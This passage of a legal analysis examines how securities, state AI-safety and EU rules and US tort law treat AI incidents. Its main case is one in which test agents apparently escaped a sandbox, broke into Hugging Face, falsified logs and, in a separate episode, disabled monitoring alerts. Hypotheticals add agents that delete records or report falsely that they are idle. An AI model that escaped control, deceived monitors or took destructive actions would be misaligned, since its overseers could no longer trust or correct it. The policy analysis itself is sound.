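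The retailer would dispute that the deletion was "unauthorized". It could argue, as it might under state breach laws, that it gave the agent a login and permissions, so the deletion was its own act. That argument is weaker here because Item 106(a) does not require an unauthorized person, and the SEC generally counts accidents as unauthorized. A clerk who deletes the wrong table also has a valid login and permission to use it, but the company has not authorized the loss.

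If none of the people who run the retailer wanted or approved the deletion, it was an accident from the company's point of view. The retailer might argue that the agent deleted the records on purpose, but an AI agent is not a legal person, and its "purpose" cannot easily replace the intentions of the people who run the company. A court or the SEC would probably agree that the deletion was an accident, though the SEC's discussion of accidents does not cover software that chooses its own steps.

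The agent's instructions would still matter. If a manager told it to delete every account that had been inactive for five years, and it did, the company authorized the deletion, and the manager's later regret does not make it an accident. The loss would be accidental if the agent misjudged which accounts were inactive. Vague instructions help the retailer less than they might under California's breach law, since an outcome nobody foresaw is still an accident.

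Whether the retailer had to file would probably depend on whether the loss was material. Losing half its customer records for an afternoon would be a nuisance, but a permanent loss just before the holiday season could affect the year's results. The cause could matter more if the company sold AI agents to other businesses, because shareholders would care a great deal that its own product had deleted the records, even if the loss itself didn't concern them.

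If the retailer was sure that the loss was material but unsure whether it resulted from a cybersecurity incident, filing under Item 1.05 would be the safest choice. Filing under Item 8.01 within the same four days would inform investors just as quickly, but Item 8.01 might be the wrong item.

### Which AI developers the rule covers

Item 1.05 covers companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded securities. Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have long been among them. Foreign companies with US listings report material incidents on Form 6-K instead, if they also disclose them at home or to their shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with private investment. A privately held developer does not have to file Form 8-K, however large it is, until its registration for a public share offering takes effect.

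A public company may have to disclose an incident at a private AI developer whose services it uses. If a breach at the developer exposes a listed bank's data, the bank must consider whether the breach is material to its shareholders. The developer itself may have no duty under securities law to tell anyone.

Even for a listed developer, the definition fits badly when its model attacks someone else. It covers only danger to systems or information that the reporting company owns or uses. If a listed company had been in OpenAI's position in July 2026, it would have had two reasons to treat the episode as its own incident, even though the main damage was to Hugging Face. Its models had escaped from a test environment inside its own network, and it was a Hugging Face customer, so the models may have broken into some systems it used. If they had attacked an organization whose systems the developer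 didn't use, only the escape would have counted. The developer might then have had to tell investors about the harm to that organization only as a source of lawsuits, lost business or future risk.

### Liability for a softened description

A company that reports an incident must not mislead investors about it. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies over how they had described intrusions arising from the SolarWinds attack. In that attack, Russian hackers secretly altered a widely used SolarWinds program to get into the networks of SolarWinds customers. In December, the SEC announced a settlement with Flagstar, a bank, over how it had described another intrusion. None of the five companies admitted or denied the findings.

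| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Intruders had already got in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Generic statements about intrusions and their risks | It had suffered an intrusion itself | $995,000 |
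| Mimecast | An account that left out important details | What kind of code the intruder took, and how many encrypted credentials it accessed | $990,000 |
| Flagstar | Someone had gained unauthorized access to its network and customer data | The intruder had copied data on about 1.5 million people and disrupted its systems | $3.55 million |

The companies in these cases understated what had happened or wrote about it as though it had not happened yet. None of the cases concerned a false cause, but a company can mislead investors about a cause in the same ways. Unisys's mistake, describing a past event as a future risk, is especially easy to repeat with AI. A company would repeat it by warning that its AI agents "could take unintended actions" when one has already wiped a customer's database. A company that blames "a software error" when it knows that an intruder exploited the error omits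 part of what investors need to know.

The cases are a weaker guide than their penalties suggest. The companies settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. Two of the five commissioners also dissented from the October cases, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing the companies over immaterial details.

The SEC had little success when it did go to court. In October 2023, it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security and the cyberattack on it. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the Form 8-K that SolarWinds had filed two days after learning of the attack. He judged the filing by what the company knew at the time. He let a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website continue, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

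The ruling should reassure companies that report an AI incident early and get the cause wrong in good faith. If Hugging Face had been a listed company, it could have reported on July 16 that an unknown intruder had attacked it without misleading anyone, since that was what it knew at the time. Repeating that account after July 21, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, would have been misleading.

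Under the SEC's Rule 13a-11, failing to file under Item 1.05 does not in itself count as securities fraud, although the SEC can still punish the missed filing. This protection does not cover false statements in the form. According to ComplianceHub.wiki, as of May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing. A company unsure whether a malfunction qualifies may therefore find it less risky to stay silent than to publish an explanation that later proves wrong.

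### The campaign to repeal Item 1.05

In May 2025, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 (SIFMA, *Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025). They argued that companies have to disclose an attack before they have contained it or finished investigating it, which harms the companies and tells investors little of use. They also said that public disclosure conflicts with the confidential reports companies make to other agencies to protect critical infrastructure. They added that companies remained confused about when to use Item 1.05, Item 8.01 or neither, and that early disclosure could worsen a company's position on insurance and liability.

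Their most striking complaint was that criminals use the rule for extortion. In November 2023, the ransomware gang AlphV reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the breach. MeridianLink had not broken the rule, because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until December. The example still shows that criminals see the threat of disclosure as a way to pressure victims.

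Some members of Congress had made similar complaints at a House hearing, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). Four consumer and privacy groups disagreed, writing in Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) that after 18 months the rule was already giving investors relevant information about companies' security.

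Both sides have some evidence. Many early filings reported no material impact, which supports the trade associations' claim that investors learned little. The associations also say that the older disclosure rules would protect investors well enough, but the SEC had found that under those rules companies varied in how specifically they described the cause, scope and impact of incidents.

The dispute has since become part of a wider review. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins ordered a comprehensive review of the regulation and invited suggestions. The same five associations responded with a letter on April 10, 2026, which Gharia (2026) summarizes in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. They again asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. If the SEC would not, they wanted it to adopt the bank regulators' definition, which requires actual harm and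 material disruption, and to count only systems within the company's control.

This fallback would change which AI incidents investors hear about. CB Financial would probably not have had to file, because its incident disrupted nothing, and a breach at a company's AI vendor might no longer count. The fallback is meant to reduce reporting, but it could make some malfunctions easier to include, because the bank regulators' definition covers failed upgrades and does not contain the word "unauthorized". A retailer whose agent deleted its records and halted its sales could no longer argue that the incident didn't count because the company had authorized the agent.

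The SEC has not adopted either proposal, and Item 1.05 remains in force. BCLP's *Cyber-Ready Boards* (2026) described the four-day deadline as current law in May 2026. The SEC (2026) has proposed a separate set of disclosure reforms on executive and director pay.

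## Reportable incidents under AI safety laws

A listed company reports an incident to investors because of its effect on the company. AI safety laws require the model's developer to report, even if all the damage was to someone else. Unlike most breach laws, the US state AI safety laws also make the duty to report depend on the incident's cause. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's network, its developer may have to report the break-in if the agent had been hiding its activity, but not if an engineer had connected a test to the internet by mistake.

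Three states have such laws: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. They do not cover companies that only use such a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The retailer whose agent deleted its customer records would have no obligations under these laws.

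### The four critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four categories of these incidents, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat them almost word for word.

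| Category | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone without authority accessed, changed or copied out the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | The model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
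| Loss of control | The developer or user lost control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior | None, but the conduct must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The harm requirements exclude some alarming events. If spies copied a developer's most capable model and nobody had yet come to harm, the developer would have nothing to report. It might never have anything to report, because whoever used the stolen model would do so on other computers, where the developer couldn't see the results. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticize the laws on this ground. They find that deception is the only trigger in SB 53 that works without confirmed harm. (They quote the weights category as covering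 property damage too, but that wording comes from the act's separate whistleblower rules.)

The categories also treat the four cause labels unequally. Most of them cover autonomous model action. A cyberattack on the developer counts only if it reaches the weights and someone is hurt. Misuse clearly counts only when the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction. The catastrophic-harm category includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a billion-dollar hack, the developer might therefore have no duty to report it.

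The definition does not include malfunction or human error. California's legislators listed "malfunctions", alongside malicious uses, as a source of catastrophic risk in the findings at the start of SB 53, but a fault is reportable only if it fits one of the four categories. The most likely category is loss of control, a term that none of the three acts defines.

This narrowness was a political choice. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

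### Deadlines and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
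| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from such an incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer must report, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027 as the Illinois act's start date, though the act's requirements for a published safety framework and an independent audit don't start until 2028.

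In New York and Illinois, a developer can't delay the reporting deadline by waiting to label the incident. The 72 hours start once it knows enough to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that staff had seen odd behavior but had not yet recognized it as deception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to make sure their procedures let them distinguish "a technical bug" from a critical safety incident in time for New York's deadline. It also warns that the federal government, which wants to limit state regulation of AI, may challenge the New York and California laws.

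The report can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies. On the California and New York forms, the developer must also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Giving the reasons commits the developer to a cause, because it can't explain why an event counts as deception without describing what the model did to deceive the developer.

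### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's was the only one of these laws in force. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena divided that category into three elements and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. Their analysis predates the publication of METR's investigation by about a month, and some of METR's findings are directly relevant to it.

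The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

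METR's findings about falsified records answer much of that question. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which is deception in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could object, though weakly, that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. A company running more than a thousand agents at once has to monitor them largely with software, so a rule limited to lies told to people would miss most of what the legislature was worried about.

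The deception is harder to connect to a control. The agents did defeat one control, the isolated test environment, but they did it by exploiting a software flaw rather than deceiving anyone. They aimed their false records at a scoring check that they expected but OpenAI never ran. SB 53 covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that an attempt is enough. A defense lawyer would argue that nobody can subvert monitoring that doesn't exist. Counting attempts is probably the better reading, because a model that tries to fool its monitors is a warning sign even if it misunderstands how they work.

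The second element is that the deception took place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception. If a developer sets up a fake office to see whether its model will lie to its supervisors, and the model does, the developer does not have to report it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking, not deception, so Arnold and Llerena are probably right that this element is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

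The remaining element is that the conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena find the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat.

The incident did, arguably, pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law lists the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and two of them closely match this incident: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The target, Hugging Face, distributes models and datasets that other companies run on their own machines, so an intruder that altered them could have done damage far beyond Hugging Face. But the company found no sign that the agents had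 altered anything public, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets.

The word "increased" is also a problem because the statute gives no baseline. A developer that had already rated its model as dangerous could argue that an attack only confirmed the rating. This argument may soon become common. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said less than a month after its disclosure that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If Astra later carried out such an attack, the incident might "demonstrate" less new risk than the same attack by a model that everyone had thought harmless.

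Arnold and Llerena's conclusion therefore still holds, but it depends more on the risk element than it did in July. A developer in OpenAI's position could defend a decision not to report, though there is a real chance the defense would fail.

### Who disagrees, and whether anyone has filed a report

California officials take a firmer view than Arnold and Llerena. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR's report came out 16 days later, so Snow could not have considered its findings about falsified records. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, did not claim that it applied either, but he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once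 fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53.

The closest thing to official disagreement is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. It alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta accusing OpenAI of building models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". That accusation is very close to the deception category, and Bonta is the only official who can sue over a missed report. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

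Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face intrusion. The monitoring was real and the agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. It would still be unclear whether the agents had used deception or had simply switched something off, and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

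No critical safety incident report about the Hugging Face intrusion has become public, but that is little evidence that none was filed. Developers file through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first official information about them will be an anonymized summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce annually from January 1, 2027. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but OpenAI could have done that without filing anything under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

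Members of the public can also use the portal. Hugging Face, for instance, could have reported the break-in, but it could not have shown that the agents had deceived anyone at OpenAI because it had no access to their logs there. Outsiders can usually see the harm an AI agent has done, but the developer holds the evidence of deception and also decides whether the event qualifies.

### The EU AI Act

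The European Union's AI Act starts from the harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

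This definition applies whether a model deceived its developer, a criminal misused it or an engineer set it up wrongly. HSF Kramer wrote in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that whether an event is a serious incident depends on its consequences.

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the intrusion. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

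The Hugging Face intrusion does not obviously meet the definition. It killed nobody and destroyed no property, and the disruption was reversible. It would most likely qualify, if at all, as a breach of an obligation that protects fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. Someone may have committed such a breach if the stolen datasets contained Europeans' personal data. Gomez and colleagues argue that this part of the definition is hardly usable in practice, because a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

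OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not yet apply to most of the agents, because they ran on the unreleased model and Article 2(8) exempts the testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. This argument would not cover the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. OpenAI is among the signatories. The periods run from the point when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

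| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The five-day reporting period applies both when an outsider steals a model's weights and when the model copies its own weights out of the developer's control ("self-exfiltration"). The developer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a thief or the model was responsible before it reports. It must report even if no one was hurt, whereas the American laws cover stolen weights only if someone was hurt as a result.

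However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), and a voluntary code can't add to the Act. A provider could argue that the five-day period applies only if the breach also caused one of those harms. The AI Office could answer that a signatory should report serious breaches because it promised to. Between July 19 and July 21, OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion, so on that view it would have owed an initial report by July 26 at the latest.

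Once a report is due, the Code requires the provider to describe the chain of events in the initial report and to supply a root cause analysis later. The provider must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate medical devices, to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty has little practical effect for now because an amending package agreed in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into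 regulated products such as medical devices.

### One break-in under three labels

Suppose that in February 2027 a large frontier developer that has signed the Code of Practice is testing the hacking ability of a model it already sells in the United States and Europe. Overnight, one of the developer's agents breaks into a logistics company's network, copies the company's contracts and shuts its warehouses for a day. The company loses $30 million and nobody is hurt.

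**"Our model deceived us."** The logs show that the agent falsely reported to the developer's monitoring software that it was idle. This is a stronger case than the Hugging Face intrusion because the false records defeated the monitoring. If the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. A cautious developer would file without spending long on whether that condition is met, since a report takes a few lines and failing to file one can cost $1 million in each state.

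**"Our model was misused."** Now suppose one of the developer's employees had a grudge against the logistics company and told the agent to attack it. The agent obeyed and hid nothing. None of the four categories applies, so the developer does not have to report the incident in any of the three states.

**"Our test was misconfigured."** In this version, an engineer entered a real internet address instead of a simulated one, and the agent mistook the logistics company for part of the exercise. The agent deceived nobody, so again no report is due. But California and New York also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If this developer had promised to run hacking tests only in isolation, it may have broken that promise, and the maximum penalty is the same as for a missed report.

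The analysis would change if a warehouse worker had broken an arm when the machinery stopped. The loss-of-control category would then clearly apply to the agent that deceived its developer. It might not apply to the misused agent, which someone other than the developer controlled throughout. In the misconfigured test, the developer could say that the agent had followed its instructions exactly. A regulator would answer that a company has lost control of its software if the software is attacking a stranger without the company's knowledge.

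| Label | State laws, nobody hurt | State laws, one worker hurt | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model deceived us" | Report, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Report | Report within 5 days |
| "Our model was misused" | No report | Arguable | Report within 5 days |
| "Our test was misconfigured" | No report, but perhaps a breach of the developer's own framework | Probably report | Report within 5 days |

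If the AI Office's wider reading is right, the deadline under the Code is the same in every row because the model's involvement led to a cyberattack each time, and only the explanation in the report would differ.

Real incidents seldom fit one row. At OpenAI, the test environment had a flaw and the agents tried to falsify their records. A developer in that position could truthfully tell the public that its test was badly set up, but the duty to report depends on everything that happened, so the developer would still have to search the logs for deception. All three acts also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that blamed the test setup while withholding evidence of falsified logs would struggle to use that exception.

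Reporting an incident does not mean accepting blame for it. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm.

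## Product defect or outside attack: who is liable for the harm

A regulator can fine a company over an incident, but the people harmed usually have to sue for compensation. Unless they can rely on a contract, their main options are to claim that a product was defective (product liability) or that someone failed to take reasonable care (negligence). A company that calls an incident a malfunction invites a claim that its product was defective, while one that calls it a cyberattack can try to blame the attacker.

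*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which either a product defect or an outside attack could have caused the harm. An AI agent controls the appliances in someone's home. While the resident is asleep, it turns on the electric stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If the resident sues the company that made and sold the agent, the company might say that the agent malfunctioned or that a hacker sent the command.

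### Two kinds of claim

Under US product liability law, a company that sells a defective product is generally liable for the injuries the defect causes. Many courts take their definitions from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of US law written by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. Poor warnings can also make a product defective.

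If a file became corrupted before the company shipped the agent, the resident could allege a manufacturing defect. If every copy would have turned on the stove in the same circumstances, the resident would allege a design defect and might argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation before heating an unattended stove. Most complaints about AI models will probably concern design, because copies of a model are normally identical. Liability for AI is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must show that the risk was foreseeable and that the maker could reasonably have reduced it.

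A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. The resident would have to show what the company did wrong, such as skipping safety tests, but not that the agent was a product. Negligence also applies to companies that have sold nothing, so it can cover a model still in testing.

### Inferring a defect from the failure

A plaintiff in a product case normally has to identify a specific defect. This is hard with an AI model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers that even its developer cannot read like ordinary code. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability lets a jury instead infer from the failure itself that the product was defective when sold.

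In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the two conditions for this "malfunction theory". The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect, and it must not be "solely the result" of something other than a defect present when the product was sold. Plaintiffs can use evidence such as similar accidents with the same product, or expert testimony that rules out other explanations.

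A company that says its agent malfunctioned has conceded much of what the resident needs to prove. It can still argue that the fault arose after the sale, for example, because the resident connected the agent to a faulty stove. If it says that a hacker sent the command, it disputes the inference directly. Beglinger's *A Broken Theory*, an article about surgical robots, describes a version of the test that requires plaintiffs to present evidence that rules out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. A plausible hack is one of those causes. But the word "solely" in section 3 helps the resident, because a hacker who got in through a badly designed login was not the only cause.

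*Coates* also shows how narrow the malfunction theory can be. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. Her experts examined the car and removed the module that controls the airbags, which had recorded neither the crash nor the deployment. One expert proposed taking the module apart, but nobody did.

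The court ruled on August 31, 2026 that Coates could not use the malfunction theory, because the car was still available for inspection. The theory is for people who, through no fault of their own, cannot get direct evidence, usually because the accident destroyed the product or someone threw it away. Other courts disagree about whether it applies to a product that still exists. Coates would have lost anyway, because the court thought it too speculative to trace the fault back to Ford when the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners, several repairs and more than 93,000 miles.

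This reasoning could help or hurt someone suing over an AI system. The model that turned on the stove probably still exists on the company's servers, so the company could argue that it is available and the resident should find the defect. The resident could reply that, unlike Coates, an ordinary customer has never possessed the product and can inspect it only if a court orders the company to cooperate. The company may also have updated or retired the model since the fire.

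A second part of the Third Circuit's reasoning favors the resident. The court was cautious partly because a car leaves its maker's control, after which many other things can go wrong with it. It contrasted this with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident. In the nineteenth-century English case that named the rule, a barrel of flour under a warehouse owner's control fell from the warehouse window onto a passer-by. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like the warehouse owner than like Ford.

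### A third party's crime as a superseding cause

A defendant that blames a cyberattack is usually arguing that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model instruction for juries, gives the elements of the defense. Applied to the stove, the argument runs:

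1. A hacker committed a crime by sending the command.
2. The hacker did this after the company's own conduct, which was to sell the agent with a weak default password.
3. The company did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the weak password to commit this type of crime.
4. The company is therefore not responsible for the fire, even if the weak password was careless.

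The company has to prove its case, and if it does, it pays nothing. Under the instruction, the jury cannot divide the blame between the company and the hacker.

The resident would normally accept that a crime occurred and that it came later, but dispute that it was unforeseeable. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that its conduct was likely to give someone the opportunity to commit it. Under section 449, a third party's act does not prevent liability, even if it was criminal, if the likelihood of such an act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a warehouse owner who negligently leaves the doors unlocked cannot avoid liability by pointing to the thieves, because theft is the hazard that locks are meant to prevent.

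Section 449 is especially damaging to a defendant that blames hackers. Passwords, encryption and access logs exist mainly to guard against intruders, so a company that was careless about them nearly always failed to guard against the kind of attack that happened. The defense is stronger if the security was reasonable and the attack was new. Courts also do not treat a crime as foreseeable merely because somebody could have imagined it.

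Courts applied these rules in two data-breach cases. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, which reached the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, employees sued UPMC, a hospital group, after criminals stole the personal data of all 62,000 current and former staff and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. The lower courts dismissed the negligence claim, and one cited the rule that a third party's crime is a superseding cause.

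In 2018, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reinstated the claim. It held that UPMC had created the risk by collecting and storing the data, and therefore owed its employees reasonable care. The crime did not remove that duty, because a cybercriminal might take advantage of the alleged weaknesses. The court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

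*In re Sonic Corp. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2021) examined the evidence in more detail. In 2017, hackers stole payment card data from 762 Sonic drive-in restaurants using a login that Sonic had issued to a payment-system supplier. The login was always active, had a weak password and did not require a second form of identification. Banks sued Sonic for the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraudulent charges, and Sonic argued that the hackers were the real cause.

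Judge James Gwin, applying Oklahoma law, asked whether the hack was independent of Sonic's alleged negligence, enough by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Sonic had to establish all three, and the facts on each were in dispute. Many other retailers had suffered similar breaches, and Sonic used stronger checks on its other logins. When Sonic added a second identification step to the login at issue, the hackers lost access to the card data. Gwin left the question of cause to a jury.

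The judge also relied on a report by the outside firm Sonic hired to investigate the breach. He thought the report was probably admissible as a statement by Sonic's own agent. A company that commissions an investigation into an AI incident may therefore produce evidence about the cause that plaintiffs can use.

Other courts have also been reluctant to end such cases early. According to Orrick (2023), a federal appeals court revived a data-breach suit and repeated the rule that a jury should generally decide whether a criminal attack was foreseeable. MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025) reports that claims can proceed against Progress Software, whose file-transfer program hackers had exploited. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that the cloud company, whose breach affected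 at least 165 organizations, also failed to get claims dismissed. These rulings show that blaming a hacker rarely gets a negligence suit dismissed, but they came before trial and did not decide whether the companies must pay.

The defense may be weaker still against a product claim. In *Collins v. Navistar*, a case quoted in the notes to the California instruction, someone threw concrete at a truck's windshield and killed the driver. His family blamed the windshield's design. The appeals court ruled that the superseding-cause instruction should not have applied to the design claims, partly because the thrower had not chosen the truck for a flaw in its windshield. A software company could point out that hackers do choose targets for their flaws. The plaintiff would answer that a safe design has to resist such attacks.

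### How precisely a company must foresee the harm

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the event is described. The company may win if the question is whether it could have foreseen that a hacker would hide a command in an online recipe and the agent would obey it at 3 a.m., but it will probably lose if the question is whether someone might misuse an agent that controls a stove. The description also matters when no hacker is involved, since developers can say that nobody could have predicted the particular steps a model took.

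Abungu argues that courts should assess foreseeability by broad category, treating it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse". Misalignment here means the model pursues something its developer did not intend. If courts accepted this argument, the cause label would matter much less to whether a developer owed a duty of care, because all three causes would count as foreseeable.

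Abungu discusses two other legal scholars who reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law is adequate as long as courts consider the category of harm. Abungu also argues for favoring plaintiffs because developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to interpret, and should not benefit when those systems surprise them.

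That argument is strongest where a developer could have built a more predictable system at a reasonable cost, and less persuasive where no such system would do the job. Abungu would also keep the courts' detailed factual inquiry into whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. The proposal covers only personal injury under US law, so it would give little help to a company that lost money.

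### Whether AI software is a product in US courts

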